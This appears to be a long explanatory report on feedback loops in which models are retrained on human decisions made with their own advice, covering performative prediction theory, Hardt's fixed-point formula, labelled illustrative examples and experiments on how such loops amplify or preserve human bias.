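A flat curve at 4.35 has its fixed point there, and a faithful loop would reach it in a single retraining. A company that started with a grade 6 model would lose more than a grade and a half, although its staff would still do better than people working alone. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. The pay may have encouraged this, since participants earned a fixed sum per task and a bonus for any grade of 5 or more. The grades are expert opinion rather than ground truth.

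Other tasks give steeper relationships. Merali (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found that 300 professional translators did better work with models trained with more computing power. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 programmers models of different strengths and found that better models made them more productive, though not in proportion to the models' scores on standard tests. Neither result can be compared with the 45-degree line, because model quality and the quality of people's work are measured on different scales.

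Many more studies test a single model and so give one point on a curve. Two radiologists in *Automated grading and diagnosis of sacroiliitis on CT images* graded inflammation of the joints at the base of the spine, first alone and then with a model. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with AI advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. For *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists looked for a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. All figures are percentages, and the gain is in points:

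| Task | Model alone | People alone | People with model | Human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inflammation, radiologist 1 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 93.1 | +7.7 |
| Joint inflammation, radiologist 2 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 92.3 | +6.9 |
| Fact-checking | 70 | not given | 66 | −4 |
| Written cases | about 90 | 74 | 76 | about −14 |
| Bowel obstruction, sick children recognised | 81.7 | 49.7 | 47.6 | −34.1 |
| Bowel obstruction, healthy children recognised | 81.7 | 77.1 | 93.0 | +11.3 |

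The gains for joint inflammation may be overstated, because the radiologists had already seen the cases once when they graded them with the model. The average in the X-ray study can mislead, because a successor model trained on the decisions in that study would recognise healthy children more reliably but miss many more sick ones.

If people's reactions to right and wrong suggestions don't depend on how good the model is overall, the curve is again a straight line, F(u) = W + (A − W)u, where A is people's accuracy when the suggestion is right and W is their accuracy when it is wrong. Its fixed point is W/(1 − A + W). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports both accuracies from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. For very experienced radiologists,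 A was 82.3% and W was 45.5%, so the fixed point is about 0.72. For inexperienced radiologists, A was 79.7% and W was 19.8%, so the fixed point is about 0.49.

These curves have slopes of 0.37 and 0.60, much steeper than in the knapsack task, perhaps because a reader can't check a mammogram rating by adding up numbers. The calculation probably exaggerates the decline, because the first ten suggestions were all correct to make the system seem credible, and readers would presumably stop trusting a model that was wrong half the time. But poor advice can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025), clinicians chose the right treatment significantly less often with inaccurate predictions than with none.

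Very few studies have followed people and a model over several rounds and measured the results against correct answers. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), 20 people repeatedly revised their instructions to a language model that labelled data, with no correct labels to check against. After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine of them, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Nobody retrained the model between revisions. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants believed that the system learned from their feedback between three rounds. The researchers actually held its accuracy at 80% to separate the effect of giving feedback from the effect of a better system.

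### Designing a study that estimates a curve

An organisation that wants its own curve can copy most of the knapsack procedure, with some changes:

1. **Choose cases with an established truth.** Mozannar and colleagues, for example, used hidden tests to decide whether a program worked. Score the answers in more than one way, and count missed cases and false alarms separately.
2. **Prepare models over a wide range of quality.** Include some well below unaided staff and some well above. Train them on past staff decisions if possible, so that their mistakes resemble those of the models the loop will produce.
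3. **Keep everything else about the models alike.** In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, four AI systems were all 66% accurate, but people's accuracy with them ranged from 67% to 78%, depending on how informative the AI's stated confidence was. That spread is more than three times the whole rise of the knapsack curve.
4. **Assign people at random, one model each, with a control group that has none.** The control group gives the unaided level.
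5. **Put most participants where the curve may cross the 45-degree line.** In the knapsack experiment, 64 people were plenty to establish a gain of 17.5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one point at the best model, the study would have needed roughly 700 people there instead of 191.
6. **Repeat the measurement once people have experience.** Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked the facts in AI-generated sentences. As they improved with practice, even the most useful form of AI assistance stopped helping, and forms that pushed them towards the AI's verdict became harmful. A curve from the first week may be wrong by the time of the first retraining.
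7. **Close the loop at least once.** Train a model on the participants' answers, score it against the truth, and give it to new participants. The score tests faithful copying, and the new participants' results show whether people treat a model that has learned from people like them in the way the curve predicts.

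## Measuring how far the model shapes the data it is retrained on

A quality curve requires a controlled study and cases with known answers. A company that has neither can still measure its *feedback strength*, b, the amount the next training label moves when the deployed model's prediction moves by one unit. If staff enter a price £7 higher whenever the model suggests one £10 higher, b is 0.7. From b and a few predictions, the company can work out whether its loop will settle, how soon, and on which answers, but not whether those answers are right.

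### The condition for settling

The approach comes from Perdomo and colleagues' theory of performative prediction. They call plain retraining *repeated risk minimisation*, because each new model is the one with the lowest average error (the risk) on the data that arose under the last. A *distribution map* pairs every model the diagnostic company could deploy with the data that would result, in this case the diagnoses doctors would enter while using that model. The company never sees the whole map, because each cycle reveals the data for only one model.

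Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a single stable model from any start if

sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness.

*Sensitivity* is the furthest the data can move when the model moves by one unit. *Smoothness*, despite its name, is a number: the most that the slope of the error can change when the data move by one unit. *Strong convexity* measures how sharply the error rises on either side of the best model. If it is low, many models do almost equally well, and a small change in the data can move the best one a long way. The condition follows in three steps:

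1. Move the deployed model by one unit. The data move by at most the sensitivity.
2. The slope of the average error then changes by at most sensitivity × smoothness.
3. The best model is where the slope is zero. That point moves by at most sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity.

If the last number is below 1, retraining any two different models produces successors that are closer together than the originals. For the squared error of a single number, the strong convexity and smoothness constants are equal, so the condition is just that a one-unit change in the prediction moves the labels by less than one unit.

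The same number also limits how fast the process converges, and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the number approaches 1. At 0.5, the distance to the end point falls below 1% of its initial size in 7 cycles. This takes 13 cycles at 0.7, 44 at 0.9, and 459 at 0.99.

Retraining reaches the stable model only in the limit, so in practice people stop once the updates are small enough, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. With strong feedback they may stop far too early. If each update is b times the previous one, the distance still to go is b/(1 − b) times the latest update. An update of 1 therefore leaves about 2.3 to go when b is 0.7 and 99 when b is 0.99.

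The survey also warns that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. A loop may still settle, because sensitivity is the largest response anywhere on the map, including places the loop never visits. On the invented quality curve with a tipping point, the slope exceeded 1 in the middle, but loops still settled at one end or the other.

*Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a 2021 blog post, gives a reason to doubt that the condition holds when people are involved. A small update can make a model more accurate overall and still contradict what its users have learned to expect from it. If they then stop trusting it and make every decision themselves, a small change in the model has caused a large change in the labels.

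### Stable and optimal models

A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error of any model on the data that result from its own use. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that result from that model's use. Retraining is a search for a stable model, because each round fits a model to the latest data as if they were fixed.

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, show that retraining can settle on a forecast far from the one with the lowest error. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a forecast of m leads to outcomes whose mean and standard deviation are both 1 + 0.5m. The stable forecast is 2, since it leads to outcomes that average 2. Their standard deviation is also 2, so the mean squared error is 4. A forecast of 0 leads to outcomes that average 1, so it is wrong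 on average, but the outcomes vary less and the mean squared error is only 2. Retraining would not settle on this better forecast, because after one cycle at 0 it would move to 1.

Kabra and Patel prove that the stable and optimal models coincide if the model shifts only the average of the data, not the spread, and the feedback is below 1. More generally, *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends a result by Perdomo and colleagues that the two models are close when the data respond weakly to the model.

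In a loop with a fixed truth, "optimal" is misleading because the company measures error against people's decisions. If doctors accept every suggestion, every model has zero error on the labels it leads to and is therefore both stable and optimal, even one that suggests pneumonia for every patient.

### Hardt's formula for the next model

The convergence condition gives little information about where the loop ends up. Hardt derives an explicit answer by assuming that the average label for each kind of case is s + b × m, where m is the current model's prediction, b is how strongly that prediction affects the label, and s is a *stable signal*, the part of the label that the model does not influence. His example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch a video. The video's quality contributes a stable signal, but the platform also places videos with high predictions more prominently,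 which increases their watch time.

Training that minimises squared error reproduces the average label, given enough data and a flexible enough model. The next model is therefore

m<sub>t+1</sub> = s + b × m<sub>t</sub>.

Setting the two models equal gives the fixed point, s/(1 − b). The formula is a straight line with slope b, so by the slope test the loop converges from any starting point exactly when b is between −1 and 1. b might be negative for traffic forecasts, when drivers crowd onto the road a forecast recommends. If b = 1, the model changes by s every cycle, so there is no fixed point unless s is zero.

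This result holds even if the mix of cases changes, as long as every kind of case keeps appearing. If a hospital's model attracts more elderly patients, the hospital will have more labels for them, but the average label for a given kind of patient will be the same. The formula also covers yes-or-no decisions when people's log-odds of answering yes (the logarithm of the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) equal a signal plus b times the model's log-odds. Retraining with the usual loss for such decisions then follows the same recursion.

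Suppose people average the model's suggestion with their own view, giving weight b to the suggestion and 1 − b to their own view. The stable signal in the formula is then (1 − b) × their unaided judgement, and dividing by 1 − b gives a fixed point equal to their unaided judgement. Hardt's signal is whatever the model does not influence. It includes any bias people had before the model arrived, so it need not be something true, such as the quality of a video.

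### An illustration: from 60 to 110

In an invented example, appraisers value houses that rarely sell, so nobody learns the true values. A typical house is worth 100 (in thousands of pounds), but appraisers working alone say 110 on average. When they see a model's suggestion, they give it a weight of 0.7. The stable signal is 0.3 × 110 = 33, so the next model's estimate is 33 plus 0.7 times the current model's estimate. The first model's estimate is 60.

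| Model | Prediction | Change from previous | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 60.0 | | −40.0 |
| 2nd | 75.0 | 15.0 | −25.0 |
| 3rd | 85.5 | 10.5 | −14.5 |
| 4th | 92.9 | 7.4 | −7.1 |
| 5th | 98.0 | 5.1 | −2.0 |
| 6th | 101.6 | 3.6 | +1.6 |
| 7th | 104.1 | 2.5 | +4.1 |
| 20th | 109.9 | 0.0 | +9.9 |

The predictions pass the true value between the fifth and sixth models and settle at 110, the appraisers' own bias. The company sees the predictions and the changes but not the errors. The column of changes doesn't show when improvement turns into decline, because each change is still 30% smaller than the one before.

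The influence of the first model fades completely. A loop that started at 150 would also end at 110. If the company paid for a perfect first model, at 100, the next three models would give estimates of 103, 105.1 and 106.6, and that loop would end at 110 too. The weight of 0.7 affects only how quickly the loop approaches 110.

The first three models are enough to calculate the fixed point. Hardt's method divides the second change by the first, which gives b = 10.5/15 = 0.7. The signal is 75 − 0.7 × 60 = 33, and the fixed point is 33/(1 − 0.7) = 110. For a model that makes predictions about many cases, the method multiplies the two changes for each case, adds up the products and divides the total by the sum of the squared first changes. The method works even if the loop isn't converging. Hardt points out that one could stop after two retrainings and jump straight to the fixed point.

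The calculation does not use the true value of 100. If the house were really worth 90 or 130, the company would see the same three models and calculate the same end point. Jumping straight to that end point would save a dozen retrainings but would also take the company past the true value. It may be wiser to treat the end point as a warning and have independent experts check some of the values the loop is approaching.

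The example also shows a weakness of the quality curve, which is that the next step depends on the direction of the model's error as well as its size. A model at 90 and a model at 110 are both wrong by 10. With the first, appraisers enter 33 + 63 = 96, so the next model is wrong by only 4. With the second, they enter 110, so the next model is still wrong by 10. Decisions are most accurate with a model at about 95.7, because its error cancels the appraisers' bias. A perfect model leads to decisions that are wrong by 3. A quality curve can be a good guide only if the models a company tests err in the same direction as the models its loop will produce.

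*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* provides some evidence from real house prices, using changes to the algorithm behind the property website Zillow's price estimates as natural experiments. Listing and selling outcomes respond significantly to the estimate, and Zillow quickly updates the estimates for a home and comparable ones after a listing or sale. A simulation suggests that disturbances die out, as they would with b below 1. The loop could still settle at the wrong price, as it does in the appraisal example, where disturbances also die out but the final value is 10% too high.

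### Controlling strong feedback with a penalty

If b is above 1, plain retraining grows without limit. Take a video with a stable signal of 10 and b = 1.5. A prediction of 60 seconds leads to 100, then 160, then 250. Hardt's remedy is *regularisation*, which here means adding λ times the squared prediction to the error that training minimises. Large predictions become costly, and the next model is

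m<sub>t+1</sub> = (s + b × m<sub>t</sub>)/(1 + λ).

The loop now converges when b is between −(1 + λ) and 1 + λ, and it settles at s/(1 + λ − b). With λ = 1, the predictions fall from 60 to 50, 42.5 and 36.9, and they continue to approach 20.

The value of 20 has no meaning as a number of seconds, since with λ = 2 the loop would settle at 6.7 instead. The ratios between videos are preserved, because a video with twice the signal ends up with twice the prediction. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its scale. This may be enough for a platform that only needs to rank videos, though not for a doctor choosing a dose. Where only ranking matters, a company can also rescale each model to the same overall size before deploying it. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of the signal from almost any first model, however strong the positive feedback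 is.

Even the ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong everywhere. Suppose two videos have signals of 10 and 12, but b is 0.8 for the first and 0.6 for the second, perhaps because the first is in a part of the site where placement matters more. Without a penalty they settle at 50 and 30, so the video with the weaker signal ranks higher.

When b is below 1, the loop converges without a penalty, and adding one moves the end point. In the appraisal example, λ = 0.1 would bring the loop to 33/0.4 = 82.5. A penalty of 0.03 would bring it to 33/0.33 = 100, the true value, but nobody could choose that penalty without already knowing how biased the appraisers are. A company that uses a penalty can still calculate b and the unpenalised end point from three models. It multiplies the ratio of the two changes by 1 + λ to get b, then multiplies the settled prediction by (1 + λ − b)/(1 − b)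 to get the unpenalised end point. In the example, this converts 82.5 back to 110.

Kabra and Patel also consider a penalty on the distance between the new model and the old one, which makes each step smaller but leaves the fixed point unchanged. In Hardt's recursion, it changes the factor b to (b + λ)/(1 + λ). With b = −2, for example, the predictions would swing ever more widely, but λ = 1 changes the factor to −0.5 and the swings die out. The penalty can't help when b is above 1, because the new factor is then also above 1.

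### When the first model decides the outcome

Even when a loop converges to the same fixed point from any starting point, the first model's influence may take very long to fade. At b = 0.99, halving the distance to the fixed point takes 69 cycles, so the first model largely determines the outcome for the life of most systems.

When the loop has several fixed points, where it starts can affect where it ends up. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) gives a small example in which a model predicts the chance of an event, and the actual chance rises from 0 to 1 along a curve as the prediction rises. A prediction of 0 makes the event impossible and a prediction of 1 makes it certain, so both are stable and perfectly accurate. With the paper's curve, full retraining takes a first prediction of 0.20 to 0.17, 0.11, 0.02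 and then practically 0. A first prediction of 0.25 goes to 0.28, 0.33, 0.45, 0.65 and on to 1. The tipping point is near 0.23.

In the appraisal example, a changing weight would not by itself produce two end points. As long as the appraisers' own view stays at 110 and they always move at least some fixed share of the way from the suggestion towards it, each cycle brings the model closer to 110. The starting point can matter if they sometimes accept suggestions outright. Suppose they enter any suggestion within 5 of their own view unchanged and treat the others as before. A model anywhere between 105 and 115 then stays where it is. The loop that starts at 60 stops at 105.9, and one that starts at 150 stops at 114.7.

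The appraisers' own view might also drift towards what the model shows them. The end point is then no longer 110, but a calculation that treats the signal as stable will still give 110.

### Measuring b by adding noise

The three-model method works only if nothing but the model changes during those cycles. A company can avoid the wait, and most of that assumption, by running a small experiment.

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, designed a method for detecting feedback in models inside large software systems, where nobody knows every way a prediction may influence later data. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes a typical case. A classifier estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, partly from the price of clicks on ads shown for that query. Another team starts using the classifier's output to fetch more ads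 for commercial queries. This raises the price of clicks, which makes the classifier even more confident that those queries are commercial, although nobody has retrained it.

Wager and colleagues add a small random number to each prediction before publishing it, then regress the later predictions on this noise. Only feedback could make later predictions depend on the noise, so the slope estimates b. Comparing today's predictions with tomorrow's would not reveal the feedback, because the two are strongly correlated even without it. Trends can move both, and an unusually high prediction tends to return towards normal by itself.

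In a loop that trains on people's decisions, the company can regress the decisions themselves on the noise, without training another model. If the appraisers see suggestions that are 2 too high in a random half of cases and 2 too low in the rest, their entries in the two halves will differ by 2.8 on average, so b = 2.8/4 = 0.7. Together with the average suggestion of 60 and the average entry of 75, this is enough to calculate the end point:

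60 + (75 − 60)/(1 − 0.7) = 110.

The standard error of b is the natural scatter of the decisions divided by the size of the noise and by the square root of the number of cases. With a scatter of 20, noise of 2 and 10,000 cases, the standard error is 20/(2 × 100) = 0.1. Halving it requires four times as many cases or twice as much noise. House values differ by much more than 20, but most of that variation can be predicted from the original suggestion. Wager and colleagues show that subtracting the predictable part first makes the estimate more precise.

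Adding more noise makes the corrections for feedback steadier but the advice worse. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* tests this trade-off in a simulation with 100,000 predictions a week for a year and natural noise of size 1. The simulated company uses its estimate of the feedback to remove that feedback from the next week's data. Added noise of 0.1 left the corrections erratic, 0.7 worked well, and 1.3 worsened the early predictions without making the later ones much steadier. A hospital would have less freedom to choose the amount of noise, because it would be giving some doctors deliberately altered risk estimates.

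Removing the estimated feedback also works in the appraisal example, but it recovers only the appraisers' unaided judgement. If an appraiser enters 75 after seeing a suggestion of 60, 42 of the 75 comes from the model (0.7 × 60). Dividing the remaining 33 by the appraisers' weight of 0.3 gives an unaided judgement of 110.

Adding small noise also measures the response only near the current predictions, so it would not show what appraisers do when a suggestion is absurd. Wager and colleagues extend the method to responses that curve or jump by combining measurements made at many prediction levels. In a pilot study, they added artificial feedback to logged data from a search-engine classifier and recovered the approximate shape of that feedback, but they did not measure feedback in the live system.

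### What can make the calculation wrong

The end point is very sensitive to errors in b, because the formula divides by 1 − b. If the third model in the appraisal example came out at 84.5 or 86.5 instead of 85.5 because of which cases were in its training data, the calculated end point would be 101 or 124. Someone who knew the true value would take 101 as a sign that the loop was approaching the truth. A standard error of 0.1 for b in the noise experiment leaves the end point at least as uncertain, since b = 0.6 puts it at 97.5 and b = 0.8 puts it at 135.

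The three-model method works worse if the company waits until the loop has nearly settled. Kabra and Patel prove that if each model learns from the same limited number of cases, the loop never stops moving at random around its fixed point. When sampling error moves each new model by about 2, the predictions scatter by about 2.8 if b is 0.7 and by 6.4 if b is 0.95. Once the loop is near its fixed point, consecutive changes are mostly chance movements and their reversals. Over many measurements, the ratio of consecutive changes would come out near −0.15 for a loop whose true b is 0.7, so strong positive feedback would look like weak negative feedback. The random movement dies out if the company uses ever more cases per cycle, or if it keeps the number constant and steadily increases the penalty on changes between models.

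**Unequal feedback.** Hardt's method also works on each kind of case separately, but it can mislead when applied to an average over different kinds. Suppose half the houses are unusual and half are ordinary, and appraisers give the model a weight of 0.9 for the unusual ones and 0.3 for the ordinary ones, with all other figures unchanged. The average prediction goes from 60 to 80 to 87.5. The ratio is then 0.375 and the calculated end point is 92, but predictions for both groups are heading for 110. A company can detect this error by repeating the calculation a few cycles later. As predictions for ordinary houses settle, most of the remaining change comes from unusual houses, and the ratio rises towards 0.9.

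**Changes over time.** If the signal or b varies from cycle to cycle, Hardt shows that the first model's influence still fades as long as the size of b stays below some limit under 1. But the ratio of two changes no longer equals b. Suppose the appraisers grow tired and their weight on the model rises from 0.7 to 0.8 after the first cycle. The third model is then 82 and the ratio is 7/15 = 0.47, so the company underestimates the model's influence just as it has grown. The company could avoid this error by using the noise experiment, which compares decisions made in the same period.

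Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study loops in which a share α of the data comes from an outside source that the model does not influence and that may change over time. In Hardt's terms, this lowers the feedback strength from b to (1 − α)b, so a loop with b = 1.5 can still converge if more than a third of its data comes from outside. If the outside source keeps changing, the loop follows a moving target instead of settling. Lee and Zrnic prove that the loop's total extra error grows at most in proportion to the total distance the target moves.

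A steady trend can even hide a bias. If true house values and the appraisers' own views both rise by 3 per cycle, the model ends up trailing the appraisers' views by 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10, which cancels their upward bias of 10. The model would look accurate when checked against sale prices until the market stopped rising, and would then drift to 10 above the true values.

**Memory of earlier models.** So far, each set of labels has depended only on the model in use at the time. Brown and colleagues also let the labels depend on the previous state of the population. In one of their examples, the new outcome is 1 + ε × the previous outcome + ε × the current model's prediction. The current model has learned to predict the previous outcome, so that outcome counts twice and the effective feedback is 2ε. Retraining therefore fails to converge when ε is above one half, whereas without memory it would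 converge for any ε below 1. A noise experiment lasting one cycle would measure only the direct effect, so at ε = 0.6 it would suggest that differences shrink by 40% per cycle when they actually grow by 20%.

Brown and colleagues also simulate loan applicants who adjust their applications to a bank's model, with some responding to outdated versions of it. The loop settles more slowly when applicants react more strongly, and very strong reactions make it cycle. The same simulation without memory does not produce these cycles.

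When plain retraining fails to settle, a company can instead train on all the data so far and then deploy a random choice among the models it has produced. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Farina and Perdomo prove that this can reach a stable result without any assumption about how the data respond. In the earlier example of doctors who treat everyone above a risk of one half, plain retraining never settles, but training on all past outcomes keeps the predicted risk close to one half, and treatment switches on and off as the prediction crosses that threshold.

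## Checking whether retraining shrinks or enlarges people's errors

The cycle depends on both feedback strength and how closely the next model follows people's labels. The model may not copy those labels faithfully, though it is convenient to assume that it does. It can be much more accurate than the people who labelled its data and still repeat some of their errors more consistently than they did.

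### Why models seldom copy faithfully

Suppose many doctors see the same kind of chest case, and 70% of them record a clot while 30% record pneumonia. A classifier that always answers "clot" agrees with 70% of these labels. One that answers "clot" at random 70% of the time, and "pneumonia" otherwise, agrees with only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Training that minimises error therefore favours the majority answer for each kind of case, which is called *majority learning*. If the patients have clots, the model avoids the mistakes that 30% of the doctors made, but if they have pneumonia, it gets every such case wrong, even though 30% of the doctors got it right.

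A generative model learns the whole distribution of people's answers, so a company can get either a faithful copy or a majority vote from one training run, depending on how it draws the answers. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model which draws its answers at random from the learned distribution never beats the best of the people it learned from, provided they all label equal shares of the same cases. Lowering the *temperature*, which makes the most probable answers even more likely, turns the same model into a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300. At a temperature near zero, both models played at a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in the data.

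The right answer doesn't need an absolute majority. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors. A model trained on their statements answered over 80% of the questions correctly, because the wrong answers were spread over so many alternatives that the right one was usually the most common. But real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and then taking the most common answer doesn't help. The model can still learn the right answer if people comment mostly on what they know. A hospital that sends lung cases to lung specialists already gets some of this benefit.

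### An illustration: 64, 80 and 72 per cent

The following numbers are invented. Staff make yes-or-no decisions about many equally common types of case. For 80% of the types, 70% of staff are right when they work alone, and for the other 20%, only 40% are right. A model learns the majority answer for each type from their decisions, and staff then follow the model in a random half of cases.

| Share of correct answers | Easier types (80%) | Harder types (20%) | All cases |
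|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| First model | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| People with the model | 85% | 20% | 72% |
| Next model | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The human gain is −8 points. Under faithful copying, the accuracy of successive models would fall to 72%, 68% and 66%, approaching 64%. The next model and all later ones stay at 80% under majority learning, because their accuracy depends on whether most of the decisions about each type are right, and following the model half the time hasn't changed that for any type.

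This stability leaves patients with the harder types of condition worse off. Before the model, they had a 40% chance of a correct decision, and a second opinion might have helped. Now the chance is 20%. Retraining can't correct the error, because when the model is wrong, the share of people who are right can't exceed the 40% who would have been right alone. Persuading staff to follow the model less would raise the chance of a correct decision back towards 40%, but the next model would still learn the wrong answer.

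Majority learning also needs enough labels. With one label per type, a model that memorises its data is only as accurate as people, at 64%. Its accuracy rises to 70% with three labels, 79% with eleven and about 82% with thirty-one. With still more labels, accuracy falls to 80%, because large samples no longer produce a correct majority by chance in the harder types, where most people are wrong.

The first model can have a permanent influence here. Suppose the company had paid for verified labels and started with a model that was right about everything. In the harder types, 70% of decisions would then be right: the half that follow the model and 40% of the rest. The next model would learn the right answer from that majority, and later models would stay at 100% accuracy because the majority label doesn't change until its share falls below half. In the appraisal example, a perfect first model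 lost its advantage within a few cycles because training on a continuous estimate reproduces the average label, which moves a little each time.

The same mechanism can also preserve the first model's errors. If that model is wrong about one of the easier types, only 35% of decisions about that type are right, so the next model is wrong too. Let p be the share of people who are right on their own and w the share of decisions that follow the model. A wrong answer persists through retraining when (1 − w) × p is below one half, and a right one persists when w + (1 − w) × p is above one half. For p = 0.7, wrong answers persist once people follow the model in more than about 29% of cases.

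People who can tell good suggestions from bad ones do better than this. Berger and colleagues found switching rates of 34% towards right answers and 20% towards wrong ones. At those rates, 56% of decisions about an easier type would be right even when the model was wrong, so one retraining would correct the model. If the model was right about a harder type, 60% of decisions would be correct and it would stay right after retraining, but retraining would still never correct a wrong answer about a harder type.

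### A small shared bias in a laboratory loop

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants, including one turn of such a loop with real people. In the first stage, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder than the midpoint, but people called 53% of them "more sad". The figure fell from 57% in the first quarter of the session to 52% afterwards, although nobody had told them about the bias.

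The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. The network classified 65% of them as "more sad". To find out why the bias had grown, they also trained the network on three artificial sets of labels. In the table, bias is the percentage of "more sad" answers minus the correct 50%.

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels | Accuracy of network | Bias of network |
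|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True answers, 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly more "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The same 3-point bias stayed at 3 points with clean labels but grew to 50 with random ones, where the network called every array "more sad". Majority learning explains both results. Random labels contain no information about the individual array, so the best guess is always "more sad", which matches 53% of the labels. With clean labels, the few switched ones are outnumbered among similar arrays and have little effect. Participants' answers lay between these two cases. The network trained on them was slightly more accurate than the participants but five times as biased, so a company that checked only accuracy would have counted it as an improvement.

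In the last stage, 50 new people judged 300 arrays each. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" for 49.9% of arrays before they worked with the network, 56.3% on average while they worked with it, and 61.4% in the last block. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for the same array, so they had adopted the bias themselves and were no longer just accepting suggestions.

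For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people. A second group studied the first group's answers and then called 54.8% of new arrays "more sad", which is not significantly more than the 53% they had learned from. A third group saw the second group's answers and showed no significant increase in bias. Two further groups received false information about whose answers they were seeing:

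| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | Network | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points, not significant |

Whether people accepted a particular answer depended mostly on the label. How much bias they absorbed also depended on the source, probably because the network's answers were more biased and more consistent.

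A loop can improve people's judgement by the same route. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a field of moving dots was going from left to right. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always right, one that was 25 points too high on average, and one with large random errors, each time giving their estimate before seeing the algorithm's. With the accurate algorithm, the average error of their estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. The noisy algorithm was as far from the truth as the biased one on average, but it did not make people significantly more biased. In follow-up studies with 50 people each, both the improvement and the bias increased with practice. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, though the two effects were equally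 large, so asking staff whether a model has influenced them is a poor test.

These results cover only one turn of the loop, since nobody trained a second network on the answers of people who had worked with the first. The noise test suggests that a second network would be even more biased if its labels were equally noisy and further from balance, but it is unknown where the growth would stop. It is also unknown how long the acquired bias lasts. The tasks were simple and quick, and the algorithms in the dots experiment followed fixed rules that the researchers had written instead of learning from people. A third experiment used a real system, the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose pictures of financial managers showed white men 85% of the time. After seeing them, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%, though that question has no established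 true answer.

### Later studies and longer loops

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tested how models affect people. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in a medical setting and found that warning people about possible AI errors reduced how much of the AI's bias they acquired. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people matched the racial preferences of a moderately biased system almost exactly. It concludes that biases compound over generations of models, which is a plausible extrapolation from the separate steps, but the experiments did not measure it. In the illustration above, a shared error reaches its full size in the first model and stays that size.

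Evidence from forecasting suggests that models inherit many of their errors from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of language models across categories of questions with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87. Because the human forecasts predate ChatGPT, the models can't have caused the human biases. The paper argues that people who consult a language model have their existing errors confirmed and lose chances to correct them, and it therefore calls the model "a bias lock, not a bias source". This resembles the harder types in the illustration, where the share of correct decisions fell from 40% to 20%. However, the correlation shows only that the biases are similar, and the locking is an interpretation.

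Chains of people can preserve a machine's good ideas too. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), each generation of participants learned to solve network puzzles from members of the previous generation. Some chains began with an AI that used a counterintuitive strategy. Participants could see each candidate's average score when choosing whom to learn from, which gives a good strategy an advantage it lacks in a loop where nobody measures the truth. The AI did not learn from the participants.

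*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested the feedback loop with a small group of real annotators. They labelled tweets with suggestions from models that the researchers kept updating on each person's own labels. After only 40 further labels, every personal model disagreed with the original one on at least ten tweets. One annotator accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, and the annotator who accepted the most in the second round had suggestions closer to the original model's. With so few people, these results only hint that adapting a model to a person does not always make it more persuasive.

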